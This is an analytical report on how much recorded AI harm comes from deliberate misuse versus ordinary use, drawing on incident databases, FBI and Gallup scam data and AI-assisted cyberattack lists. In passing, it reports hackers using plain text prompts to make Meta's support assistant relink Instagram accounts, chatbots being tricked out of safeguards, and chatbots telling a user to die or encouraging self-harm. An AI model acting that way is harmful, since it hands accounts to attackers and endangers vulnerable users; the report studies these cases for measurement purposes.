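# How Much Real AI Harm Comes from Attackers and How Much from Ordinary Use

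## How AI harm is recorded and sorted by cause

Some people deliberately tamper with someone else's AI system or use one to do harm, as when a fraudster clones a daughter's voice and calls her parents for money. AI systems also hurt people without anyone intending it, while being used as their makers intended, as when a car with driver assistance hits a barrier or a benefits algorithm cuts a disabled person's hours of care. People disagree about how much of the harm so far comes from each. Some think deliberate misuse is now the largest cause, some think ordinary use is, and others doubt that past shares are much of a guide to the worst harms to come.

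The share of AI harm attributed to malicious use depends on who keeps the records, which events they include and how they sort them, so it can vary widely even within one study. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) pooled 9,001 events in which an AI system had led to harm, and malicious use made up 43 per cent of them. The researchers then kept only the 1,901 events that they could match to the filings of companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, and the share fell to 8 per cent. It fell because records of scams and fakes often list no company behind the AI (1,706 of the 3,828 malicious incidents had none), whereas the company is easy to identify in an event such as a Tesla crash.

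### The three public databases

Most counts of AI harm start from one of three public collections of AI incidents. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm.

The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which opened in November 2020. The database borrows its idea from aviation but uses the word "incident" more broadly. Its article *Defining an “AI Incident”* explains that aviation investigators call a cockpit fire an "incident" if the crew quickly puts it out and an "accident" if it burns the crew. The database counts both kinds of event as incidents. In the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) ask editors to apply a "but-for" test: would this harm probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system? If not, the event qualifies, even if the system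 was far from the main cause. Editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

In the guide, an event is a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot behaving dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts, but one detecting its own fault and shutting down usually does not. Weaknesses that nobody has exploited go into a separate file of "issues". The AI Incident Database gives the example of a report that slight changes to street signs can fool image-recognition software.

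Volunteers supply the reports in the AI Incident Database. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions. Of these, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, most of whom seem to have come across an article and sent it in. A human editor then decides whether the article describes a new event, which gets its own number, or belongs under an existing one. One number may cover a single victim or a whole campaign. The numbers had reached 1,697 by September 2026, according to the database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*.

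AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent public-interest project. It covers controversies as well as harmful events, and includes automation that few engineers would call AI. Like the AI Incident Database, it is curated by hand, but its records have been thinner. Turri and Dzombak (2023), in *Why We Need to Know More*, compared the fields in the two databases and found that AIAAIC gave the year and the operator of a system, while the AI Incident Database gave start and end dates and the developer as well. This matters for sorting by cause because the operator's name alone does not show whether the developer, the operator or some third person meant harm. Allmendinger and colleagues found 2,872 distinct incidents since 2016 in the two databases together. Given the size of the AI Incident Database, more than a thousand of these must come from AIAAIC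 alone.

The third collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, gathers events automatically from news stories instead of relying on volunteers to submit them. It belongs to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and is developed by the OECD's expert group on AI incidents. Its first phase began in 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Incidents*. The monitor defines an incident as an event that caused actual harm, meaning injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard". As the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* described the process in 2025, a news service that scans more than 150,000 articles a day passes on clusters of stories about AI. One language model discards the clusters that look irrelevant, and a larger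 one labels the rest as incidents or hazards. The models then assess the individual articles in each cluster, and the majority result can overturn the cluster's label.

Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor, compared with 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database at the time. The monitor's entries also include duplicates and general news. Its software attaches articles to an event for four days, so a lawsuit or a long feature that appears a month later may well enter as a new event. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they got 77 matches, of which three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general trend stories. In late September 2026, the monitor listed the news that the AI company Anthropic had warned of existential risks in its share prospectus.

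Allmendinger and colleagues screened every OECD entry for harm that had really occurred and merged duplicates across all three collections, but 6,129 of their 9,001 incidents still come from the OECD monitor. Any share calculated from the pooled data therefore mostly reflects an automated reading of the news, and all three collections are skewed toward what journalists choose to cover.

### Six mechanisms and three groups

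None of this sorts harm by cause. The most useful scheme for doing so comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. For *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) traced how deploying a system led to damage in more than 200 entries of the AI Incident Database, identified recurring patterns, and then checked them against a new random sample of 200. The resulting scheme has six mechanisms. The last column of the table sorts them into three groups to help compare harm from attackers with harm from ordinary use.

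| Mechanism | How the harm comes about | Example | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system to do harm | An app that makes fake nude images of real people | Harm by design |
| Misuse | A user turns a system to harm against its developer's intentions | Forum users make a voice-cloning tool speak hatefully in celebrities' voices | Attackers |
| Attack on an AI system | Someone manipulates the system so that it misbehaves | A user's prompt tricks a chatbot out of its safeguards | Attackers |
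| AI failure | The system errs, breaks down, degrades or gives biased output | An algorithm in Arkansas miscalculates home-care hours for disabled people | Ordinary use |
| Failure of human oversight | People who should catch the system's errors let them through | Reviewers uphold a voice-recognition system's accusations of cheating | Ordinary use |
| Integration harm | A working system does damage in the setting where someone has put it | Gunfire sensors send police on so many calls that they reach other emergencies late | Ordinary use |

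A casual count tends to miss oversight failures and integration harm. In the cheating case, a testing company ran software over recordings of an English exam for immigrants to Britain, looking for hired stand-ins. The software flagged 97 per cent of the recordings, a rate that should have raised doubts about its accuracy. Two staff members had to agree before a result became invalid, but reviewers still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The British government cancelled visas because of these results. In the Chicago gunfire case, the harm occurred without any malfunction. The sensors led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice the earlier number, and officers then arrived later at 911 calls and made fewer arrests there.

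Hoffmann classes harm by design as intentional harm, alongside misuse and attacks. This complicates a comparison of attackers with ordinary use, because harm by design has features of both. A person who makes a fake nude with an app built for that purpose is using it as the provider intended, as in ordinary use, but both the person and the provider mean harm or at least do not mind it. The class also includes weapons that an army may lawfully fire and shopping sites accused of rigging their search results in favour of their own brands. Counting the whole class on either side would add several percentage points to that side's share without any new evidence, so it is better to report it separately.

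The line between harm by design and misuse is also hard to draw in practice. Outsiders can rarely tell which model produced a fake image, and in 48 of the 200 sampled incidents Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had abused a general tool or built a special one. An incident can also involve more than one mechanism. Someone who tricks a chatbot out of its safeguards to get a phishing email has both attacked the system and misused it. Hoffmann gives such an incident both labels, so her counts add up to more than the number of incidents.

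### Four cases

In a deepfake scam, a criminal might use a commercial tool to imitate a relative's voice and ask for a money transfer. This is misuse, even though the tool worked perfectly, because the user meant harm and the developer did not. Atherton and McGregor would record the event even if a bank clerk stopped the payment, since the clerk is outside the system. If the criminal had bought software written for fraud, the case would be classed as harm by design.

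In April 2026 hackers took over Instagram accounts through the AI support assistant of Meta, which owns Instagram. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, the hackers needed only plain text prompts to get the assistant to link existing accounts to new email addresses they supplied. The victims included the former Obama White House account and the retailer Sephora, and some accounts were defaced or put up for sale. By Hoffmann's definitions this is an attack on an AI system, so the harm counts as caused by attackers. But one can also fault Meta for giving a chatbot power over passwords, and published tables classify such events differently. Allmendinger and colleagues put attacks on AI systems in a broad category of "system failures", together with plain errors. A reader who takes "failure" to mean accident will count the hackers' work as ordinary use. The AI Incident Database lists the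 hackers as "deployers" of the system alongside Meta.

A case involving Google's chatbot Gemini is easier to classify. In November 2024, a 29-year-old graduate student asked it for help with an assignment about the problems of ageing adults. The conversation began normally, but then the chatbot called him a burden on society and asked him to die. He told reporters it had frightened him for more than a day. Nobody had attacked the system and the student was using it as Google intended, so this is an AI failure and counts as ordinary use.

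A former police officer in Costa Mesa, California, reportedly used a network of licence-plate readers (cameras whose software recognises passing cars) to track a woman he was seeing and her other partners. The case is number 1697 in the AI Incident Database. A police lieutenant in Kechi, Kansas, did much the same to his estranged wife. He was under arrest by October 2022, but the case appeared among the database's new entries only in September 2026.

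The officer's case could be classified in several ways. Misuse is the natural label, because he had malicious aims and his department did not run the readers so that he could stalk people. Yet he was an intended user and needed no trick or unusual function, since the system is meant for finding out where a particular car has been. The case also looks like a failure of oversight, because a department that reviewed its officers' searches might have caught him early. It could even be called integration harm, on the view that any large force with such a tool will contain a few people who use it against their partners. Under the codebook of Allmendinger and colleagues, coders judge the use that led to the harm, not whether the system worked. That rule favours misuse, which seems the better answer because the harm began with a person who intended it. But someone who cares mostly about prevention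 could reasonably see a management problem.

### Intent as a matter of degree

The officer's intent is plain, but the intent of companies and public agencies often is not. Hoffmann describes intent as a spectrum, from harms that nobody meant or could have foreseen to harms that someone plainly wanted. Negligence and recklessness fall in between. A developer or deployer is negligent if they never considered an effect that a careful one would have considered, and reckless if the danger was easy to foresee and they went ahead anyway.

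Starbucks, for example, used an algorithm that scheduled shifts to match predicted customer traffic, which gave workers short notice and hours that varied widely. Hoffmann thinks it unlikely that the company meant to cause hardship and calls this integration harm. But suppose managers had kept the system after a year of complaints because it saved money. The workers would have suffered the same harm, but "unintentional" would be a much less accurate description of it.

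Evidence of what managers knew usually stays inside the company, so Hoffmann counts an edge case as unintentional unless something indicates otherwise. This default is reasonable, but it moves doubtful cases from harm by design into ordinary use. The share of ordinary use in her count therefore includes some recklessness that a court with access to the company's emails might classify differently.

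### Share, exposure and base rate

Suppose the sorting were perfect. A share, meaning the part of all recorded harm that has a given cause, would still say little about how dangerous anything is. For that one needs the exposure, which is the amount of use during which harm could have occurred (miles driven, conversations held), and the base rate, which is how often harm occurs per unit of exposure. The number of incidents on record is roughly

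exposure × base rate × reporting probability,

where the last term is the chance that a harmful event enters the record at all. Mengesha and colleagues make the point that raw counts mix the three together.

A hypothetical example shows how these shares can mislead. In one year, people hold 10 million conversations with a chatbot, and 1 in 100,000 ends in a harmful error, which makes 100 errors. Criminals also commit 100 voice-clone scams that year, so ordinary use accounts for 50 per cent of the harm. The next year, people hold 30 million conversations, the error rate halves, and the number of scams stays the same. There are now 150 errors, so the share from ordinary use rises to 60 per cent even though each conversation is half as risky. If newspapers report half of that year's scams but only a tenth of its errors, the databases will contain 50 scams and 15 errors, and a researcher who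 counts them will conclude that attackers cause 77 per cent of the harm.

In conversations about suicide and self-harm, chatbots seem to have done more harm in total in 2025 than in 2024, but at a lower rate. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while their share fell from 60 per cent to a third. These figures are rough because they extrapolate from OpenAI's published data on ChatGPT to all other chatbots, but the two trends differ enough that their directions are probably right.

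Nobody can do the same calculation for most attacks, because attackers do not disclose how often they try and their failures mostly go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify cyberattacks and deepfake scams but had to leave both unclassified. For voice-clone fraud, they could only divide by the number of people criminals might target, a weak substitute for the number criminals did target.

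## Incident counts and the case that misuse is the largest cause

The view that deliberate misuse is now the largest cause of AI harm rests mainly on incident counts. Most recorded incidents in the early years were accidents. From about 2021, scams and fakes made up a larger share of recorded incidents each year, and in the largest recent count, cases of malicious use outnumber failures of AI systems by more than three to one.

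### The early record

CSET tried to sort AI incidents by intent well before Hoffmann worked out her six mechanisms. Two annotators independently classified each of 100 incidents, and colleagues reviewed the results. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, they judged 72 incidents accidental and 4 deliberate or expected, and left 24 as unclear. They rated the harm negligible in 46 cases, but people died in 8.

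The definitions tilted this count towards accidents. An event was "deliberate or expected" if the system behaved more or less as someone responsible for it expected, and an accident if unexpected behaviour caused the harm. Under that rule, the hackers' takeover of Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant might well have counted as an accident, because the assistant did something Meta had not expected. But the definitions don't explain a gap as large as 72 to 4. Even if all 24 unclear cases had been deliberate, accidents would still have outnumbered deliberate cases by more than two to one.

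A simpler explanation is that outsiders had little to misuse. Booth (2026) reports in the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that the systems people cited most often before 2023 included autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation. Companies and public bodies ran nearly all of these, so a fraudster could do little with them.

In 2024 Velázquez and colleagues still found that most harm was not malicious. They used language models to sort 639 incident reports by the type of harm, its origin and its victim. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) add in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* that in the vast majority of those incidents the victim was the person using the system. That fits ordinary use, where a product hurts the customer or driver using it, better than it fits voice cloning, whose victims have usually never used the software.

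### Counts that include generative AI

Li and colleagues studied only generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images, audio or video. They went through the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC by hand and found 499 incidents. They left out the automated OECD monitor, which defines an incident more broadly. Two of the researchers practised together on a tenth of the sample, coded the rest separately and discussed every disagreement. For each incident, they recorded every "failure mode" that contributed, from a list of 14 that included made-up output, broken safety guardrails and malicious use.

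Malicious use was the most common cause, accounting for 198 of the 499 incidents, or 40 per cent. The victims had also changed, and most of these incidents harmed someone other than the user.

The choice of sample accounts for part of this. Li and colleagues included only generative AI, which excluded the car crashes, false face matches and benefits algorithms that had filled the earlier lists. Their results therefore differ from those of Velázquez and colleagues partly because they studied a different kind of technology, not just a different period. Li and colleagues also coded the worst case when a report did not establish whether anyone had been hurt. For instance, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they assumed the decision was wrong.

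Still, systems that generate video, voices or images account for around half of all incidents in the AI Incident Database, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which classifies the incidents. A pattern among generative AI incidents therefore strongly affects any overall count.

For the overall count, the initiative uses its own catalogue of risks, which has seven domains divided into 24 subdomains. Each incident gets the one domain that fits best and a separate label for intent. The labels come from a tool that Mylius built and describes in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025). The tool passes the news reports about an incident to Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet, which summarises them, picks the labels and writes a short justification for each choice.

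The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page covers 988 incidents, of which the model labelled 560 (57 per cent) as unintentional, 416 (42 per cent) as intentional and 12 as other. The largest domain was "malicious actors and misuse" with 283 incidents, followed by "AI system safety, failures and limitations" with 261. Discrimination and toxicity had 219, misinformation 109, and privacy and security 76.

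Misuse has a much wider lead in the pooled data of Allmendinger and colleagues, who used the same seven domains. Malicious actors and misuse account for 43 per cent, and AI system safety for 13 per cent. Their main coder was also a language model, Claude Opus 5.5. Its labels agreed almost perfectly with a human coder's on a test set of 100 incidents, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

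The codebook classifies close calls first by who drove the harm. If a person deliberately used AI to hurt someone, for example with a fabricated video, the incident belongs under malicious actors. If the system went wrong by itself, it belongs under misinformation (a chatbot's false answer, for example) or system safety. This is close to the distinction between attackers and ordinary use, so the 43 per cent figure is the best single number for the misuse view. It averages more than ten years of incidents, so misuse's share in recent years is higher if misuse has grown in the pooled data as it has in the AI Incident Database.

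### The largest domain and the larger half

Malicious use's first place among the seven domains is weaker evidence than it sounds, because one domain covers almost all deliberate misuse while harm from ordinary use is spread across the other six. A wrong decision about someone's benefits might be classified as discrimination, misinformation, socioeconomic harm or system safety, depending on what the news reports emphasize. Malicious use accounts for 43 percent of the pooled data and 29 percent of the 988 incidents, less than the other six domains combined in both cases.

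Both sides of that comparison also mix different kinds of incident. The malicious domain includes weapons, mass surveillance and intimate deepfakes, some of which cause harm by design. On the MIT page, its fraud subdomain includes plagiarism, so a student who hands in a chatbot's essay can be put in the same category as an extortionist. Attacks on AI systems are classified under privacy and security instead. Adding all 76 privacy and security incidents to the malicious domain would bring the attackers' total to 359 of 988, or 36 per cent.

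Allmendinger and colleagues did ask their coders more directly whether the harm came from a use the provider intended or from misuse, and, if misuse, whether the deployer, a user or a third party was responsible. The released data include the answers, but the 43 per cent comes from the risk domains instead. Tallying the answers would also require some care, because the coders were told to call a use intended if it matched the system's evident purpose. That rule would put fake nudes from an app built to make them in the same category as a chatbot's accidental error.

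Hoffmann avoids most of these problems by sorting 200 randomly chosen incidents by mechanism. She linked 89 of them, or 45 per cent, to AI failures, which she calls "by far the dominant cause of harm". For another 48, or 24 per cent, she could not tell whether the cause was misuse or harm by design. That figure excludes the cases where she could tell which of the two it was. Overall, most incidents arose from unintentional mechanisms.

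| In Hoffmann's sample of 200 | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI failure | 89 | 45% |
| Misuse or harm by design, with too little information to say which | 48 | 24% |

With 200 incidents, chance alone could move the figure for AI failures by about seven points either way.

Malicious actors lead in the MIT classification of the AI Incident Database and AI failures lead clearly in Hoffmann's, mostly because Hoffmann's "AI failure" category is much broader. It covers errors, malfunctions and biased output, which the MIT domains divide among system safety, misinformation and discrimination. Those three domains together hold 589 of the 988 incidents, or 60 per cent, although some of the content in them is deliberate. The two results are therefore compatible. Hoffmann's is the better guide to whether attackers or ordinary use did more harm across the whole history of the database, and it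 points to ordinary use.

The attackers' share depends heavily on the 48 uncertain incidents, though. It would rise by 24 percentage points if outsiders had abused general-purpose tools in all of them. If the tools had all been built to do harm, those points would go to harm by design instead. Reading the press reports more carefully would not narrow this range.

### Why "intentional" exceeds "malicious"

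Of the 988 incidents in the MIT classification, 416 are intentional and 283 fall under malicious actors. Even if all 283 were intentional, the other 133 intentional incidents would fall in other domains. People who cite the classification sometimes treat its intentional incidents as the work of criminals, which these counts don't support.

The difference comes from the scheme's definition of intentional harm, which covers any harm that was the expected outcome of pursuing a goal, even if nobody wanted to hurt anyone. The definition gives the example of an AI programmed to deceive or to show bias. An online shop that rigs its search results in favour of its own brands would also qualify. So would a company that knowingly collects personal data it has no right to, though that case would most naturally fall in the privacy domain.

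A third label in the same data supports the same conclusion. The model also labelled whether a human or the AI was the main cause of each incident, and the label was "human" in only 281. At least 127 of the intentional incidents are therefore labelled as mainly caused by the AI. These may be cases in which a system did what its operators had set it up to do, and news reports blamed the system.

Of the two numbers, 283 is much closer to what most people mean by harm from attackers. The 416 figure is more useful for judging how much harm came from choices rather than mistakes, and those choices include a good deal of corporate conduct.

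### The trend

It is tempting to line these counts up by date and read off a rise from 4 per cent to 43.

| Count | Incidents | Coder | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET's early coding on the AI Incident Database | 100 | Two annotators per incident | Deliberate or expected behaviour of the system | 4% |
| Li and colleagues | 499, generative AI only | Two researchers | Malicious use among the contributing failures | 40% |
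| MIT labels on the AI Incident Database | 988 | Claude Sonnet | Malicious actors as the main risk | 29% |
| The same | 988 | Claude Sonnet | Harm as an expected outcome | 42% |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | 9,001, from three collections | Claude Opus 5.5 | Malicious actors as the main risk | 43% |

The studies in the table differ in almost every way that could affect their results. Li and colleagues chose the technology most open to misuse. Allmendinger and colleagues took two-thirds of their incidents from the OECD monitor, which the other studies did not use. CSET's annotators judged the intent of the people responsible for the system, while the later coders considered the intent of anyone who had used it.

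The source of the news also matters. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used language models to build another collection from general news archives, a large stock of Chinese commercial news and the existing databases. Lack of robustness is the largest category, at about 20 per cent, followed by cyberattacks and weapons at 18 per cent and fraud at 12 per cent. The two malicious categories still add up to 30 per cent, but cyberattacks and weapons outrank fraud, whereas in the MIT labels the subdomain for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm holds about 6 of the 988 incidents. Editors' choices and search terms probably explain much of the difference, since it seems unlikely that China has so many more cyberattacks and so many fewer scams.

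Even two snapshots of the same classification do not quite agree. On an undated page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* lists 426 incidents, or 35 per cent of the total, under malicious actors, which implies a total of roughly 1,200. It lists 51 per cent as intentional, up from 42 per cent of the 988 incidents in the earlier snapshot. If the classifier had not changed, about nine in ten of the added incidents would have to be intentional for both figures to be right. That share is high even if there was a wave of scams. More likely, Mylius and his colleagues also moved some older incidents from one label to the other, since they have revised the tool repeatedly.

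The tracker's yearly chart is a better source for the trend because one classifier sorted every year's incidents by the same rules, so its errors would have to change over time to produce a false trend. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation in this chart rose every year between 2021 and 2025, as did the share of intentional harm and the share of incidents that the classifier attributed to humans. The share from systems that were not capable or robust enough fell over the same period.

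The MIT AI Risk Initiative attributes 57 per cent of the incidents reported for 2025 to malicious actors, a large change from earlier years. This is the strongest figure supporting the misuse case because, unlike the 43 per cent in the pooled data, it is larger than the share of the other six domains combined. However, the malicious domain still includes some harm by design.

Booth gives growth rates from the same classification that allow a rough estimate of malicious use's share of incidents in 2022. Reports of malicious use rose eightfold from 2022. Incidents of all kinds grew by 50 per cent a year up to 2024 and passed the 2024 total within the first ten months of 2025, so they had grown perhaps two and a half times overall. If malicious use made up 57 per cent of incidents at the end of the period, it made up a fifth or a little less in 2022, so its share roughly tripled in three years.

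Because the total grew so fast, the number of failures could have stayed level or risen even as their share fell. According to Booth, some kinds of ordinary harm became less common in the record in 2025, including misinformation and discrimination. Others became more common, such as cases in which a chatbot reinforced a user's delusions.

The classifier has had only a small test. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts each labeled 10 incidents from the reports and then agreed on the right labels. The staff compared the labels from eight language models with the agreed ones. On the labels for cause, which include intent, all eight models matched the agreed answers better than the two experts had matched each other. On the domain labels, the models came close to the human level. With only ten incidents, one changed answer moves a domain score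 by ten points, so the test shows little more than that the classifier isn't very bad. The initiative plans to reclassify the whole database with a newer model, which may shift the levels again. The direction of the trend is more reliable, since it appears in three separate labels and fits what the editors see coming in.

### What kind of misuse

Almost all of the growth comes from one kind of misuse. Of the tracker's 426 malicious incidents, 329 (77 per cent) fall in the subdomain of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which also includes sexual images of real people. Cyberattacks make up very few of the malicious incidents of the last three years, according to another page by the MIT AI Risk Initiative. In the AI Incident Database, then, the claim that misuse is the largest cause of harm depends on incidents of impersonation.

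Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reports that the database added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026. The largest group, as in earlier roundups, was impersonation for profit, above all fake investment opportunities. Atherton also calls this group the most repetitive, so its share of the count depends on whether editors treat similar advertisements as one campaign or as several incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues told their coding model to keep records separate when in doubt, reasoning that a wrong merger erases an incident while a missed one only leaves a duplicate. The rule makes sense for researchers who don't want to lose any incidents, but it may inflate the count for any kind of harm that the press reports in many near-identical versions.

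Misuse has nevertheless grown. Booth reports that since 2023, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those involving autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Better media coverage could explain some of the increase, but coverage of self-driving cars and chatbots grew too. Imitating a celebrity on video took skill and money before generative AI, and now anyone with a subscription can do it. It would be surprising if a tool this cheap and useful to fraudsters had not led to more misuse.

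### From 43 per cent to 8

The malicious share of incidents drops from 43 per cent to 8 per cent among those that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to company filings. Matching requires a filing both before and after the event, and only about 150 malicious incidents qualify. Missing names explain less than half of the drop, because 1,706 of the excluded malicious incidents have records that name nobody behind the AI, while nearly 2,000 have records that do name someone.

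Most of these must involve people or organisations that do not file with the regulator, such as scam operations, foreign propaganda outfits and political campaigns, all of which can count as the party that deployed the AI. Some of the best-known AI companies are also missing because they were private. Allmendinger and colleagues linked OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, Google's parent.

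About one malicious incident in 25 passes the filter, compared with one in three of all the others, so non-malicious incidents were between eight and nine times as likely to stay in the data. This is partly because of gaps in the news reports. Booth found that more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer. Atherton told him that Meta gets implicated when a scam circulates on Facebook or Instagram, while the tools behind the scam go unreported.

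The filter removes malicious incidents, but it also changes the mix of the others. If it had treated all non-malicious incidents alike, the share classed as AI system safety would have risen from 13 per cent to about 21 per cent, but it rose to 30 per cent. The remaining incidents therefore lean towards products that visibly malfunction, and five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76 per cent of them. Harm from public agencies' own systems is largely excluded, because agencies such as benefits offices have no shareholders and make no filings.

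Both percentages are therefore correct, but they describe different populations. Someone who looks at what happened to victims will find many fraudsters. An investor or regulator who looks at what large listed companies' systems have done will find mostly errors, bias and crashes, and could reasonably conclude that misuse is a minor problem. The 8 per cent is a fair estimate of how rarely attackers' work can be traced to a company answerable to American shareholders, but a poor estimate of how much AI harm attackers cause, because the filter removes them for reasons unrelated to that harm.

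## Company reports and crime figures on misuse

Incident databases give a scam that cost someone $500 the same weight as one that cost $500,000. Crime agencies and pollsters count victims and dollars instead, and AI companies can watch some misuse as it happens. Their figures leave little doubt that misuse does a lot of harm, but it is much harder to tell how much of that harm AI added to crimes people were already committing.

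### Scams

Americans report online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). According to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the centre received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. That year the FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time. There were 22,364, or 2.2 per cent of the total, and they accounted for $893 million, or 4.3 per cent of all losses.

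| Type of complaint to the FBI, 2025 | All complaints | AI-related | AI-related share of complaints | AI-related share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Romance and similar confidence fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Fake business emails asking for payment | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | 16 | 0.4% | 0% |
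| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% | 4.3% |

The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. This is partly because investment fraud, one of the costliest crimes on the list, makes up a fifth of the AI-related complaints but only 7 per cent of complaints overall. Within investment fraud the gap is much smaller, with an average loss of $145,000 for the AI-related cases and $118,500 for all cases.

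Victims reported losing just over $5 million in 2025 to distress scams, in which a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble. This is probably the best-known AI scam, but investment fraud took $632 million, about 70 per cent of the AI-related losses. Investment fraudsters use AI to keep up conversations with thousands of people and to fake celebrity endorsements.

The AI label depends on what victims write in their complaints, so it can miss crimes that involved AI and include ones that didn't. A victim who chatted for months with a computer-written persona may never suspect that AI was involved. Someone who lost money on a bogus "AI trading" product might well mention AI even if the fraudster never used any. About 8,900 of the AI-related complaints fall outside every crime type the FBI lists, so it's unclear what they are about.

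The FBI thinks the label misses a lot of AI use. AI-related investment losses were $632 million while all investment losses exceeded $8 billion, and the FBI concludes from this that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. That may be true, but the gap is not evidence for it, because the same gap would appear if victims always spotted AI and most investment fraudsters didn't use it.

### Why 12 per cent of scams is not 12 per cent of the money

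Most victims never complain to the government, so surveys reach people the FBI misses. Gallup surveyed 5,173 American adults early in 2026 for *United States of Scams* (2026). Six per cent said a scammer had tricked them out of money in 2025, which implies about 15.1 million victims. They lost $4,371 on average, from which Gallup estimates a national total of about $68 billion. A few very large losses strongly affect that average, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the total runs from $33 billion to $114 billion.

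Gallup also asked whether the scam had involved AI or a deepfake, and 12 per cent of 472 respondents, or roughly 60 people, said yes. Respondents were relying on their own judgment, and Gallup warns that victims may find AI hard to detect.

The cost of AI scams can't be calculated by taking 12 per cent of $68 billion, because the two figures describe different groups. The 12 per cent includes scams on other members of the respondent's household, while the $68 billion counts only respondents' own losses. Each household also described only its most costly scam of the year.

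The bigger problem is that scam losses are very uneven. The median loss was $500, and the mean was $5,578, about eleven times as much. At that mean, the victims of 100 scams would lose $557,800 in total. If 12 of those scams involved AI and all 12 were $500 swindles by fake online shops, AI's share of the money would be about 1 per cent. If the 12 included the two or three scams that took victims' life savings, AI's share could easily be more than half.

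The FBI's figures give shares of the money lost, but they cover an unusual group of victims. In Gallup's survey, only 13 per cent of scams were reported to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, or to federal law enforcement. Victims reported 3 per cent of scams under $125 and 20 per cent of those of $2,000 or more. Official complaints therefore over-represent large losses, and probably investment fraud, where AI is most often mentioned.

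Adjusting for unreported fraud can greatly change the FTC's loss totals. Consumers reported $15.9 billion in fraud losses for 2025, in 3 million reports, according to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). For 2024 they reported a little over $12 billion, but the FTC estimated that the true cost could have been as high as $195.9 billion. The FTC's total can't be added to the FBI's because the FTC's database includes reports from the FBI's complaint centre.

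### A range for AI-related losses

Applying two assumptions about AI's share to Gallup's total gives a rough range for losses to AI-related scams. The cautious assumption is that these scams account for 4.3 per cent of all scam losses, the same share as in losses reported to the FBI. The other is that scams involving AI cost as much on average as other scams, so the 12 per cent of scams that involve AI account for 12 per cent of losses.

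| Assumption | If Americans lost $33 billion | If they lost $68 billion | If they lost $114 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related scams take 4.3% of the money | $1.4 billion | $2.9 billion | $4.9 billion |
| AI-related scams take 12% of the money | $4.0 billion | $8.2 billion | $13.7 billion |

With Gallup's central estimate, the range is therefore about $3 billion to $8 billion for 2025. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes in 2025* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, arrived at $6.3 billion by scaling up the FBI's figures to account for underreporting. That is not independent support for the middle of the range. The federation seems to have multiplied all the FBI's figures by about seven, since AI's share of its $148.2 billion total for online crime is 4.3 per cent, the same as in the FBI's data. This assumes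 that victims of AI scams are as likely to complain as other victims.

The true figure could lie outside the range. If AI scams cost nearly twice the average, as in the FBI's complaints, and also make up 12 per cent of scams, they would have taken about $16 billion. The true figure would be higher if some victims failed to notice AI, and lower if some wrongly suspected it. But even the lowest figure in the table is well over a billion dollars in one country in one year, and the people responsible were nearly all criminals. This is stronger evidence for the misuse view than a count of incidents.

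### Cyberattacks

No agency keeps an equivalent count of cyberattacks that involved AI. The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) tries to list them from published reports, graded by strength of evidence, and had 289 by 17 November 2026. In 146 cases, the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator stated that the attackers had used AI and had direct evidence, such as usage logs. In another 110, a credible security firm or agency inferred AI use from traces such as the style of the code. In the remaining 33, AI use is only suspected.

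| Year | Attacks listed | Attacks in which AI did part of the work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
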